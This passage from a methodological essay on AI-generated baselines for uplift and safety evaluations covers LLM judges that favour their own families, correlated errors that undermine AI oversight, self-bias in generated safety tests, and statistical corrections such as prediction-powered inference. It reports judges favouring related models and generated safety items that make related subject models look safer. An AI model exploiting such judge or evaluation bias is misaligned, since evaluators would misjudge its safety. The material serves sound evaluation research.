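In every row, one judge was a GPT model and the other a Gemini model, though the versions differed between rows. When GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 were the judges, the score was close to zero even though each had supplied one student's training data. The score depends on disagreement between the judges, so it doesn't capture any bias they share. A score near zero could therefore mean either that neither judge favours its student or that both judges favour the same features in both students' answers.

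The judges could rarely tell which answers came from their own students, but a small classifier could identify the student 82.4% of the time. The bias was weakest for questions with a definite answer, such as mathematics, and stronger for writing. This suggests that it may be a problem for safety judgments, many of which are closer to opinions than to mathematics. An evaluator may also choose a judge from a different company without knowing that the subject model learned from that judge's output.

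### How often different models make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often because both are usually right, so their raw agreement is a poor measure of shared error. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, proposed a measure called CAPA that corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

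Observed agreement uses the probabilities that the models give to each answer. If one model gives two options 80% and 20% and the other gives them 60% and 40%, their agreement on that question is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56. Expected agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. For accuracies a₁ and a₂ and questions with n options, it is

a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(n − 1).

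Suppose two models agree on 88% of four-option questions. If each is right 90% of the time, independent models with that accuracy would agree on 81.3%, and κ is 0.36. If each is right only half the time, independent models would agree on 33.3%, and κ is 0.82 because the two models agree far more often than their accuracy can explain.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. κ was higher in the more accurate groups. They also had nine models judge free-text answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, even after controlling for accuracy. For instance, a large Qwen judge marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of a Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the Llama model scored higher, with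 51% against the small Qwen model's 41%.

Two models agree on wrong answers more often when they share a developer or when one of them is more accurate, but which factor matters more depends on the dataset. Among the 71 models that Kim and colleagues compared, sharing a developer raised agreement on wrong answers by 2.2 percentage points, and a one-standard-deviation rise in one model's accuracy raised it by 5.5 points. In a second dataset of 349 models, sharing a developer raised it by 6.6 points, and a one-standard-deviation rise in accuracy raised it by about 1.4.

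These measures can exaggerate how alike models are. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) criticises CAPA for assuming that independent models spread their mistakes evenly over the wrong options. If one tempting option attracts 80% of mistakes and two others attract 10% each, independent models that are both wrong will choose the same answer 66% of the time, not the 33% expected from an even spread. Differences in item difficulty cause a similar problem. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found 38 items in one dataset on which all 32 judges disagreed with the human answer. Fewer than one such item would be expected if errors were independent, but some items may be hard for any judge.

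The cause of a shared bias doesn't affect how much an evaluator should trust a unanimous panel, but it does affect which remedy will work. Adding a judge from a new developer won't help with an item that misleads every judge.

Newer evidence suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured how strongly judges' errors correlated on a general dataset. The correlation was 0.42 for leading judges from different companies and 0.40 for judges within Google's Gemini family, so using different companies didn't reduce it. Between a leading judge and an open-weight one (a model that anyone can download), it was only 0.07. Adjusting for difficulty hardly changed the correlation among the leading judges. Models can also favor the same wrong answer. When all nine of Kohli's judges were wrong, the wrong verdict was "contradiction" about half the time,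 although that is the right answer for only 16.5% of items.

Most of these studies use questions with fixed options, but many generated baselines are numbers. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had up to 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. On three of the four datasets, the errors in single answers from different models correlated at about 0.6, and models from the same family were not clearly more alike than others. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini in forecasting 568 events correlated at 0.77 on average, compared with the 0.1 to 0.3 typical of human forecasters in earlier research. This comparison may overstate the difference between models and people. The human figures come from other questions, and forecasters who know equally little about an event will all make the same error when it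 happens.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) reports an exception to the general pattern. The correlation was 0.90 among most of the leading models it tested, but only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini. With 62 tasks, the 95% interval around 0.12 runs from about −0.13 to 0.36, so this pair seems to differ from the rest. But the forecasting errors of models from the same two companies had a correlation of 0.74, so an evaluator can't assume that a pair that is independent on one kind of task will be independent on another.

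### Evidence from safety tests

The direction of self-bias is harder to predict in safety tests than in knowledge tests. A model that writes a knowledge question usually knows the answer it will count as right. In a safety test, a generator might write only requests that it recognises as harmful, which a closely related subject model would then refuse, making the subject look safe. Or it might write provocations that work especially well on models like itself.

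In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They had models write Japanese conversations in which a user tries to draw a medical assistant into unethical behaviour, such as withholding treatment from uninsured foreign patients. Two other models scored each reply from 1 (most harmful) to 10 (safest). For the Claude, Gemini and Qwen families, Liu and colleagues subtracted each model's average and each conversation's average from the scores. They then compared the results on 300 conversations written by models from the subject's own family with those on 300 written by models from other families. This comparison is close to the interaction in the crossed formula.

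Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on items generated by their own family. The differences for Gemini (−0.05) and Qwen (−0.09) were not statistically significant.

The Claude result may partly reflect the scale's upper limit. Claude models averaged 8.8 out of 10, the highest of any family. Suppose the items Claude wrote were mild enough to raise other models' scores from 6 to 9. Claude's own score could rise by at most 1.2 points, so subtracting the averages would make Claude look worse on its own items even if it had behaved perfectly. A useful check would be to compare how often each model gives a clearly harmful reply, using a scale with no upper limit, such as log-odds.

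A model can also influence a test when it is used to filter the items. Liu and colleagues kept a request only if at least two of five models refused it, which could favour the families of those five. Claude and GPT models did score far above the 6.2 average of three models from unrelated families, but Qwen scored close to that average, and Gemini and DeepSeek scored below it. With only three unrelated models for comparison, the study could easily have missed a moderate advantage.

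The evidence on safety judges is also mixed. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of risks to children, compared models' failure rates under different judges and found no strong tendency for judges to favour their own families. In *Feedback Forensics* (2025), which measures traits such as how often a model raises ethical considerations, replacing a Gemini judge with a Claude one changed the results in the direction family bias predicts, but only by about 0.02 on average. These effects may be small because the judges' instructions are more specific. The answer to "Did the reply tell the child to keep a secret?" depends less on the judge's preferences than the answer to "Which reply is better?"

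A fuller answer would require running one safety test with every combination of generators, subjects and judges. *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments* (2026) does part of this by applying the scoring methods of five safety tests to the prompts of all five, with 13 subject models. This shows whether a model's rank depends on the prompts or on the scoring. Measuring self-bias as well would require prompts from known generators and subjects that include models related to those generators.

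### Mixing models and adding human-written items

The simplest remedy for a biased generator is to use several generators. In mathematics, Yuan and colleagues reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.100 by having the models share topics, reword one another's questions and check one another's answer keys. Pooling the resulting tests lowered it to 0.022, and weighting some generators more heavily than others lowered it to 0.014. Across all their experiments, self-bias fell from 0.113 to 0.009 on average, and the correlation with results on human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more computation.

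Pooling produced most of the reduction, partly by diluting each model's advantage on its own questions. If seven models each write a seventh of the test, each has an advantage on only that seventh, and a model that wrote none of the questions has no such advantage. If A, B and C each had C's 18-point advantage from the invented table, pooling their tests would give each a 6-point advantage over a newcomer of equal ability.

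Low self-bias also doesn't guarantee a correct test. The share of correct answer keys, as assessed by o3-mini, rose only from 87.7% to 89.2%. The weighting favours generators whose results agree with the pooled results, so if most generators miss a topic, the one that correctly covers it could lose weight.

Using a judge from another developer should remove self-preference and most of the family bias that Awuni and colleagues measured, but it does less about mistakes that leading models share. Combining leading and open-weight judges adds more independent evidence, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found that it doesn't always give the most accurate majority vote, since the added judges may be less accurate. This drawback may be smaller for safety, because the leading judges lost most of their lead in accuracy on the one safety dataset in the study.

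Rewriting answers before the judge sees them can reduce bias somewhat. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite answers to remove their style, preference leakage between GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, but between Llama and Gemini it fell only from 18.8% to 14.6%. A safety evaluator would have to check that rewriting didn't also remove the harmful detail. In another test of remedies, prompting alone didn't reduce the judge's bias. The most effective remedy adjusted the judge's verdicts using a separate set of examples, and reduced an error measure based on human labels from 17.8 to 7.3.

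None of these remedies reveals a bias that every model shares. Detecting one requires items that none of the models wrote, such as human-written anchor items that all the subject models take along with the generated ones. If a model leads its rivals by 12 points on the generated items and by 4 on the anchors, the extra 8 points may be self-bias. If all the models do much better on the generated items than on the anchors, the generators may have left out something difficult, or the anchors may just be harder.

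Detecting biases of the size found in these experiments requires many anchor items. If two models each get about half of 200 anchor items right, and their answers are independent, the margin of error on the gap between their scores is about 10 points either way. The margin is smaller if the models tend to succeed on the same items. The anchors should also be new and unpublished, because items that leaked into a model's training data would raise its score on them and make its self-bias look smaller than it is.

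## Correcting a generated baseline with human data

An evaluator can use a few dozen real outcomes to correct the generated baseline, as well as to expose a bias that all the models share. Hullman and colleagues contrast this correction with what they call heuristic validation, in which researchers show that simulated people resemble real ones in some studies and then rely on simulation in related studies where they have no human data. Researchers may judge the resemblance by the direction or size of effects, by the accuracy of individual predictions, or by whether readers can tell simulated answers from human ones.

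Such evidence doesn't show how large the error could be in the next study. Hullman and colleagues cite a comparison of 156 experiments in psychology and management in which models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects. The same models also found significant effects in up to 83% of cases where people had shown none. Counting only the successful replications would make a simulator that finds effects nearly everywhere look more accurate than it is. Li and Ji found that choosing the model, prompt or population with the most realistic answers could make estimates of treatment effects worse.

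The alternative is statistical calibration, which measures the simulator's error on people from the study and subtracts it. If those people are a random sample of the population of interest, the simulator's average error on them is an unbiased estimate of its average error on the whole population. A bad simulator then makes the result less precise but doesn't bias it. This is why Ludwig and colleagues describe simulated subjects as a way to amplify human ones rather than fully replace them.

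### Prediction-powered inference

The best-known method of this kind is prediction-powered inference, or PPI. Let Y be a person's real outcome and f the outcome that a model predicts from a description of that person. The average real outcome splits into two parts:

E[Y] = E[f] + E[Y − f].

The first part needs only simulations, so the evaluator can average it over a large number of cases, N. The second part is the model's average error with its sign reversed, and it needs a calibration sample of n people. The estimate is

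(mean of f on the N cases) + (mean of Y − f on the n people).

If the model is 16 points too high for everyone, the first mean is 16 points too high and the second subtracts 16. The variance of the estimate is

Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n.

Running more simulations shrinks only the first term. The second term can be larger than Var(Y)/n, the variance of an estimate that uses the n people alone, because poor predictions add noise to each person's result.

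To deal with this, Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, put a weight λ on the simulations:

(mean of Y on the n people) + λ[(mean of f on the N cases) − (mean of f on the n people)].

A λ of 0 ignores the simulations, and a λ of 1 gives the original method. Any fixed λ leaves the estimate unbiased, because the two means of f have the same expected value. Writing σ² for the variance of Y, the variance of the estimate is

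σ²/n + λ²Var(f)(1/n + 1/N) − 2λCov(Y, f)/n,

which is smallest when

λ = Cov(Y, f) / [(1 + n/N)Var(f)].

Putting this value back into the formula gives the best achievable variance,

(σ²/n)[1 − ρ²N/(N + n)],

where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real outcomes. A simulator that adds 16 points to everybody's score has the same ρ as one that adds nothing, so a constant bias does no harm. When N is much larger than n, the bracket is close to 1 − ρ², and the n people provide as much information as n/(1 − ρ²) people would without simulations. This larger number is the effective sample size. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, show that when both outcomes and predictions are pass or fail, no other unbiased method can get more out of the same predictions in a large sample.

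The guarantee requires the calibration sample to come from the same population as the simulated cases, so 50 students can't correct a simulation of 2,000 weapons experts. If the populations differ only in known ways, an evaluator can reweight the sample. Hullman and colleagues describe a version of this method that stays valid if either the weights or the outcome model is correct.

The other condition is that nobody has trained or tuned the simulator on the calibration sample. This is easier to meet than a ban on all training leakage, because even if a model has memorised published experiments, its predictions about new people can still be corrected. But if an evaluator keeps rewriting the prompt until the simulated success rate for the 50 real people matches their actual rate, the measured error will be zero even if the simulator's predictions for other people are still wrong.

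### Fifty real novices and 2,000 simulated ones

Suppose an evaluator has descriptions of 2,050 novices, picks 50 at random to attempt a laboratory task without AI, and has a model simulate all 2,050. Of the 50 who attempt the task, 6 succeed (12%), while 14 of their simulations succeed (28%). The simulations of the other 2,000 succeed 30% of the time. The unweighted correction gives a baseline of 30% + (12% − 28%) = 14%.

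The correction's precision depends on the correlation ρ, which the table assumes is 0.2. The evaluator would see roughly this correlation if three of the six real successes were also among the 14 simulated ones.

| Method | Estimate | Standard error | Equivalent number of real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 simulations alone | 30% | 1.0 point, ignoring bias | Not applicable |
| 50 people alone | 12% | 4.6 points | 50 |
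| Unweighted correction (λ = 1) | 14% | 7.1 points | 21 |
| Best weight (λ = 0.14) | 12.3% | 4.5 points | 52 |

The simulations alone give an estimate that is far too high, even though it looks the most precise. The unweighted correction removes the bias but loses as much precision as discarding more than half of the human sample would. With the best weight, adding the 2,000 simulations improves precision about as much as adding two people to the human sample.

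Even that is optimistic, because the evaluator has to estimate λ from the same 50 people. Angelopoulos and colleagues proved that the weighted method is never worse than human data alone in the limit of large samples. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that in small samples, with normally distributed outcomes and a very large N, the method helps only if ρ exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.14 for 50 people. A safer version splits the sample in half and uses each half to set the weight for the other. It needs a ρ above 1/√(n/2 − 2), or 0.21. By these formulas, a correlation of 0.2 is equivalent to adding about one person to the sample with the simple version and losing a fraction of a person with the safer one. Pass-or-fail outcomes aren't normally distributed, so these figures are only a rough guide.

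Mani and colleagues also show that the usual confidence interval for the simple version is always narrower than the one from human data alone, so the simple version would seem better to an evaluator even when its estimate is less accurate.

A better simulator could help much more. METR found a correlation of 0.83 between its judge's time estimates and its staff's. If ρ were that high and N were very large, the effective sample would be 1/(1 − 0.83²) ≈ 3.2 times the real one, so 50 people would give about as precise an estimate as 160 people without the simulator.

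Simulated passes and fails can't reach that figure if the simulated novices succeed too often. When 30% of simulated novices and 12% of real ones succeed, ρ can't be higher than 0.56, even if every real novice who succeeds also succeeds in the simulation. The effective sample is then less than 1.5 times the real one. Asking the model for each person's probability of success removes this limit, because the probabilities can be too high on average and still be higher for people who will succeed than for those who won't.

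Rare successes cause a different problem. If 5% of novices can do the task unaided, a sample of 50 has an 8% chance of containing no successes. The estimated covariance is then zero, so λ is zero, and the method gives a baseline of 0% with a standard error of zero. The unweighted correction could give a negative success rate. An exact calculation from the human data is more informative because it shows that no successes in 50 attempts is consistent with a true rate of up to about 6%.

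Correcting the baseline also does not remove the sampling error in the AI arm. If 20 of 100 novices succeed with AI, the estimated uplift over the corrected baseline of 12.3% is 7.7 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about −4 to 20.

### Gains in practice

The gains so far have been modest. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) proposed treating human subjects as the gold standard and model predictions as extra observations that may be informative. Hullman and colleagues report that adding 100,000 predicted decisions in moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones raised the effective sample size to at most 11,275, which corresponds to a ρ of about 0.35 by the formula above.

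*Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (Krsteski, Russo et al., 2025) tested four ways of simulating answers to questions about diet, living standards and the US Supreme Court, and used 100 human answers to each question to correct the estimates. Without correction, the estimates were off by 35% to 86% of the true value on average, depending on the method. The weighted correction reduced this to between 3% and 5%. It also increased the effective sample size by 1% to 7% on average and by 14% in the best case, while the unweighted correction reduced it by 32% to 43%. The models were small and are now old, so newer ones may predict people's answers better.

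Krsteski and colleagues also asked how to divide a fixed number of human answers between fine-tuning the model and correcting its output, and found that it was better to use most of the answers for correction. Fine-tuning might raise ρ somewhat, but without a separate sample for the correction, nobody would know how much bias remained.

Better models may not raise ρ very far, because the same person may answer the same question differently on another day, and no simulator can predict that. In the blog post *Validating language models as study participants*, Hullman expects larger gains when models label text, since human labels are usually less noisy than human behaviour.

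This favours using the correction for judges. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) lists ratings of models' factuality, helpfulness and toxicity among the tasks that suit the method. Suppose 5% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a judge flags 90% of the harmful replies and 2% of the harmless ones. Chen and colleagues' formulas for such cases give a ρ of about 0.78. If people check a random 300 replies out of many thousands, the corrected estimate of the harmful share is as precise as one from about 780 human checks without the judge. A safety evaluator with a limited budget for human work may gain more by correcting a judge than by correcting simulated novices.

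Hullman and colleagues object that by the time researchers have enough human data for a stable estimate of the model's error, they may have enough to do without the model. At a ρ of 0.2, that is nearly always true. The method is more attractive when each human result is very expensive and the model is already known to predict well. Researchers can plan for this, and *mixedsubjects* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) provides software that divides a budget between human observations and predictions.

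### Replacing a control arm whose result is known

Calibration corrects the results of a single study. To find out whether a type of generated baseline is reliable more generally, evaluators can use tests from causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with cause and effect.

One of them goes back to Robert LaLonde, an economist who in 1986 re-examined a randomised trial of a US job-training programme, the National Supported Work demonstration. LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the control group with people from national surveys, and found that the statistical adjustments then in use often failed to reproduce the trial's result. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (2024) calls LaLonde's conclusion "sharply negative", but says that such methods can sometimes match a trial and that researchers now have better tools for judging when they will.

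An evaluator can test a simulator on a finished uplift trial by hiding the trial's control arm, generating a substitute, and comparing the two estimates of uplift. The trial has to be large because the hidden arm has sampling error too. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, about 6.6% of the 76 novices in the control arm succeeded unaided. At that rate, the control arm would need roughly 190 people for an 80% chance of detecting that a simulator is 5 percentage points too high.

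In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026), Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues ran a test of this kind on two field trials that encouraged people in Sweden and rural Ghana to get vaccinated against COVID-19. They simulated both arms of each trial with GPT-4o and four open models. They ran the models as released, and also ran the open models after fine-tuning them on related studies, on a fifth of the trial's own data (the pilot), or on both. They compared the simulations with the 60% of each trial's data that they had held back.

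Without pilot data, some models' estimates of vaccination rates were off by up to 75 percentage points. In the held-back Swedish data, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 points, while the four models trained on related studies predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. After fine-tuning on the pilot data, most simulated rates were within sampling error of the real ones, but this may not mean the correction succeeded.

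Batistoni and colleagues avoided that conclusion by including two forecasts that used no language model. For the five Swedish treatments, the models fine-tuned only on the pilot had a typical error of 2.3 to 3.0 points, compared with 1.7 for the pilot's own results and 2.3 for a forecast that no treatment would have any effect. The models had mostly copied the pilot, including its chance errors. In Ghana, the pilot's estimate for one of the cash payments had the wrong sign (−6.9 points, against 11.2 in the held-back data). Even a fairly large trial can be a weak test, because sampling error in the Swedish benchmark could by itself produce an error of up to 3.5 points.

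The researchers also tested the simulations as a supplement to human data. In Sweden, the best model increased the effective sample size by 15%, equivalent to adding about 250 people to a sample of 1,657. But an ordinary regression on four survey questions about vaccines came within 3 percentage points of that gain in every arm. In Ghana, where vaccination depended heavily on the village and the descriptions of people were of little use in predicting who would get vaccinated, the models brought no such gain. Any claim that a language model improves a baseline should therefore include a comparison with a simple regression on the same information.

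It is also useful to compare a simulator with a blind predictor, which isn't given the treatment. *Does Your Trial Simulator Know What the Drug Does?* (2026) made this comparison on 7,207 registered drug trials. A simulator can predict many results from the disease and the type of patient alone, so only its advantage over the blind predictor shows that it uses information about the drug. That advantage was modest for language models, with a skill score of 0.20. Their 90% intervals contained the true result only 58% to 70% of the time. The paper argues against using simulators trained on trial registries to replace or shrink control arms.

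### Tests where the true effect is zero

Epidemiologists often look for an effect where none can exist. In one well-known case, older people who had received a flu vaccine were much less likely to die than those who had not, even before flu season. The vaccine couldn't have caused that difference, so the vaccinated people must have been healthier to start with.

An evaluator can give simulated novices a sham assistant, such as one that answers every question with general encouragement. If these novices succeed more often than the simulated control arm, the simulator is raising success rates just because an assistant is present. The size of this false effect gives a rough idea of how much to discount any other simulated uplift.

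The test that Lin and colleagues propose, asking simulated people about traits that a treatment can't change, works in a similar way. They measure the difference between the arms by the total variation distance,

½ Σ |P(z | AI) − P(z | control)|,

where z runs over the possible answers. If 35% of the simulated people in the AI arm report earlier laboratory experience and 20% in the control arm do, the distance is 0.15. Some distance appears by chance. With 100 runs in each arm and a true share of 20% in both, it would average about 0.045, so evaluators need to compare the result with what chance would produce.

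If the distance is too large, Lin and colleagues ask the simulated people about another trait after each treatment, pick one answer at random from the two arms, and add it to the description used in both. They repeat this until the distance is small enough. But a test based only on eye colour would miss the problem if simulated novices reported the same eye colour in both arms but differed in laboratory experience.

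Passing these tests alone is weak evidence, because a simulator that ignores the treatment always passes. One of the released models that Batistoni and colleagues tested predicted a vaccination rate of about 2% in every Swedish arm. It would have passed any test with a true effect of zero, even though it missed the effect of the payment entirely. Zero-effect tests therefore need to be used alongside tests on known effects.

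### Past controls and surrogate outcomes

In 1976 the statistician Stuart Pocock set out six requirements for reusing control patients from earlier medical trials. They apply directly to a control arm reused from an earlier uplift trial, and they help in choosing the records a simulator learns from.

| Pocock's requirement | Equivalent for a baseline without AI |
|---|---|
| The same standard treatment | The same search engine and reference material, with AI answers switched off |
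| A recent study with the same entry rules | Recent records of people who would qualify for the new trial |
| The same way of evaluating results | The same pass marks |
| Similar patients | Similar education and laboratory experience |
| The same organisation and mostly the same investigators | The same laboratory, instructions and supervision |
| No other reason to expect different results | No new video guide, for example, that makes the task easier |

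Pocock also suggested a way to combine past and current controls. The analyst treats the past group's bias as a random draw from a distribution with a mean of zero, and gives the group less weight the larger the distribution's standard deviation is. Suppose a simulator's bias typically has a standard deviation of 7 points. For the novices above, the simulated arm would then provide about as much information as 22 real people, no matter how many simulations the evaluator ran.

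That is more than the two people gained with PPI, but it depends on the assumption about bias. With 50 real novices at 12% and the simulation at 30%, Pocock's method gives a combined estimate of about 17%, compared with 12.3% from weighted PPI. The 18-point gap suggests that the assumed standard deviation of 7 points for the bias was too small. An evaluator would have to estimate that standard deviation from earlier comparisons, and with only five comparisons it could be anywhere from about 4 to 17 points. The simulated arm could then be worth as many as 55 people or as few as 4.

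A related difficulty is that a surrogate outcome, such as a written plan in place of eight weeks of lab work, can improve while the real outcome gets worse. For example, doctors gave certain drugs to heart attack survivors because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign. A large trial in the late 1980s found that more patients died on the drugs than on a placebo.

In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed criteria for a valid surrogate. The treatment must affect both the surrogate and the real outcome, the two must be related, and the surrogate must capture the whole effect of the treatment on the real outcome. Persson and colleagues in effect make this last assumption about simulated outcomes, that once the surrogate is known, the treatment arm adds no information about the real outcome.

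To see how it can fail, suppose that 20% of novices write a good plan without AI and 60% do with it. Without AI, novices with a good plan complete the task 20% of the time and the others 2% of the time, so 5.6% succeed overall. If plans written with AI worked equally well, the success rate would rise to 12.8%. But novices may not understand a plan that an AI wrote for them. If they complete the task only 8% of the time with a good plan of this kind, the overall rate is still 5.6% and there is no uplift. A judge's rating of a plan is a surrogate too. Checking the criterion requires real outcomes from both arms, because data from the control arm alone can't show whether AI changes the relation between the surrogate and the outcome.

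### Digital twins in drug trials

Drug developers use predicted outcomes while keeping the protection of a real control arm. A model trained on records of past patients predicts how each new participant would fare on a placebo, and companies call this prediction the participant's digital twin. Statisticians use the prediction to adjust for differences between participants, much as they would use age or disease severity, rather than to replace any participant.

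In 2022 the European Medicines Agency endorsed a method of this kind for mid-stage and late-stage trials with continuous outcomes, such as a score on a symptom scale. Researchers still randomise some patients to a control arm, train the model only on earlier data, and fix the analysis in advance. In its 2023 guidance on such adjustments, the US Food and Drug Administration also asks researchers to specify them in advance and to use information from before randomisation.

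The method works because the prediction is equally wrong in both arms. Let m be a prediction for each participant that doesn't depend on which arm that person entered. In a trial that assigns half the participants to each arm, the estimated uplift is roughly

(mean of Y − m with AI) − (mean of Y − m without AI).

People are assigned to arms at random, so m has the same expected value in both arms and cancels out when they are compared. If m predicts well, Y − m varies less than Y, and the trial needs fewer people. By the same 1 − ρ² rule, a trial that would need 320 people per arm without m would need about 240 if ρ is 0.5, but 307 if ρ is 0.2.

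In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials*, Lowe, Sales and Gagnon-Bartsch (2026) used a general language model as the predictor. They first asked it whether each of 1,003 people arrested on drug charges would be arrested again, and it predicted that none would. They then gave it pairs of people, asked which person was more likely to be arrested again, and scored each person by how often the model chose them. This keeps the model's ranking of people and removes its bias about how likely rearrest is.

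The largest gain came in a trial that made some scientific papers free to read and counted later citations. For one journal or setting, the improvement was equivalent to adding nearly 50% more papers, largely because the model could read the abstracts, which ordinary statistical adjustments can't use directly. In an uplift trial, the closest equivalent to the abstracts would be participants' written accounts of their laboratory experience. Van Loon and Kanopka also study predictions as an additional measurement in experiments, rather than a substitute for people, in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*. For a developer that can still recruit a control arm, this is the safest way to use simulated novices, because a bad prediction can't bias the estimated uplift.

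### When nobody can be measured without AI

All these methods need data on human outcomes. No such data exist for some baselines, such as the success rate of professionals using the tools of 2021, or the time a company's researchers would now need without AI. The evaluator can't estimate the error in such a baseline, but can still work out how large the error would have to be to change the decision.

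Epidemiologists used this reasoning in the dispute over smoking. Smokers had about nine times the lung cancer risk of non-smokers, and sceptics suggested that some hidden trait caused both the smoking and the cancer. In 1959 Jerome Cornfield and colleagues pointed out that, to explain the difference in risk, such a trait would have to be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could identify one that was. Statisticians now call this a tipping-point analysis. A bounds analysis instead assumes the largest plausible error and reports the range of answers it allows.

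Suppose people finish a task in one hour with AI, and a model estimates that it would take them four hours without it. If the estimate could be off by up to a factor of 3 in either direction, the true unaided time is between 1 hour 20 minutes and 12 hours. The true speed-up is then between 1.3 and 12 times, a range that may be narrow enough to support some claims but not others.

| Claim | Error in the baseline that would overturn it | Possible with an error of up to 3 times? |
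|---|---|---|
| AI makes the work faster | 4 times too long | No |
| AI makes it at least twice as fast | More than 2 times too long | Yes |
| AI makes it less than 10 times as fast | 2.5 times too short | Yes |
| AI makes it less than 15 times as fast | 3.75 times too short | No |

This baseline can't support a safety decision that depends on whether work has become twice as fast. More estimates from the same model or similar ones wouldn't help, because they may have the same error.

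Even a few measurements on comparable tasks would help a lot. Suppose the estimate for a single task is typically off by a factor of 3, and someone times 20 such tasks done without AI. The average error is then known to within a factor of about 1.6. If the estimates for the timed tasks are right on average, the true speed-up is between 2.5 and 6.5 times, which is more than double. This assumes that the 20 tasks resemble the others. People may be willing to do only the easier ones without AI, and the error on the rest could be different.

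The same analysis works for success rates. Suppose a developer's threshold is an uplift of 15 percentage points over professionals with the tools of 2021. In a trial, 25% of 400 professionals succeed with AI, and a simulation puts the 2021 baseline at 12%. The estimated uplift is 13 points, just below the threshold. But if the simulated baseline is more than 2 points too high, the true uplift is above 15. Simulators have made much larger errors, as with the simulated fifth-graders. Sampling error could also change the finding. The margin of error in the AI arm is about 4 points, so the true success rate with AI could be 29%, and the uplift would then exceed 15 points even if the simulation were exactly right.

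Real people from another group may provide a firmer limit. The developer could test 400 present-day students without AI. If 20% of them succeed, the true rate for students is probably at least 16%. If professionals in 2021 would have done no worse than students today, their baseline is also at least 16%. The uplift is then at most about 13 points, even if the true rate with AI is 29%. The developer still has to defend the assumption about professionals, but other experts can examine it without knowing anything about the simulator or trusting a model to predict success rates to within 2 points.
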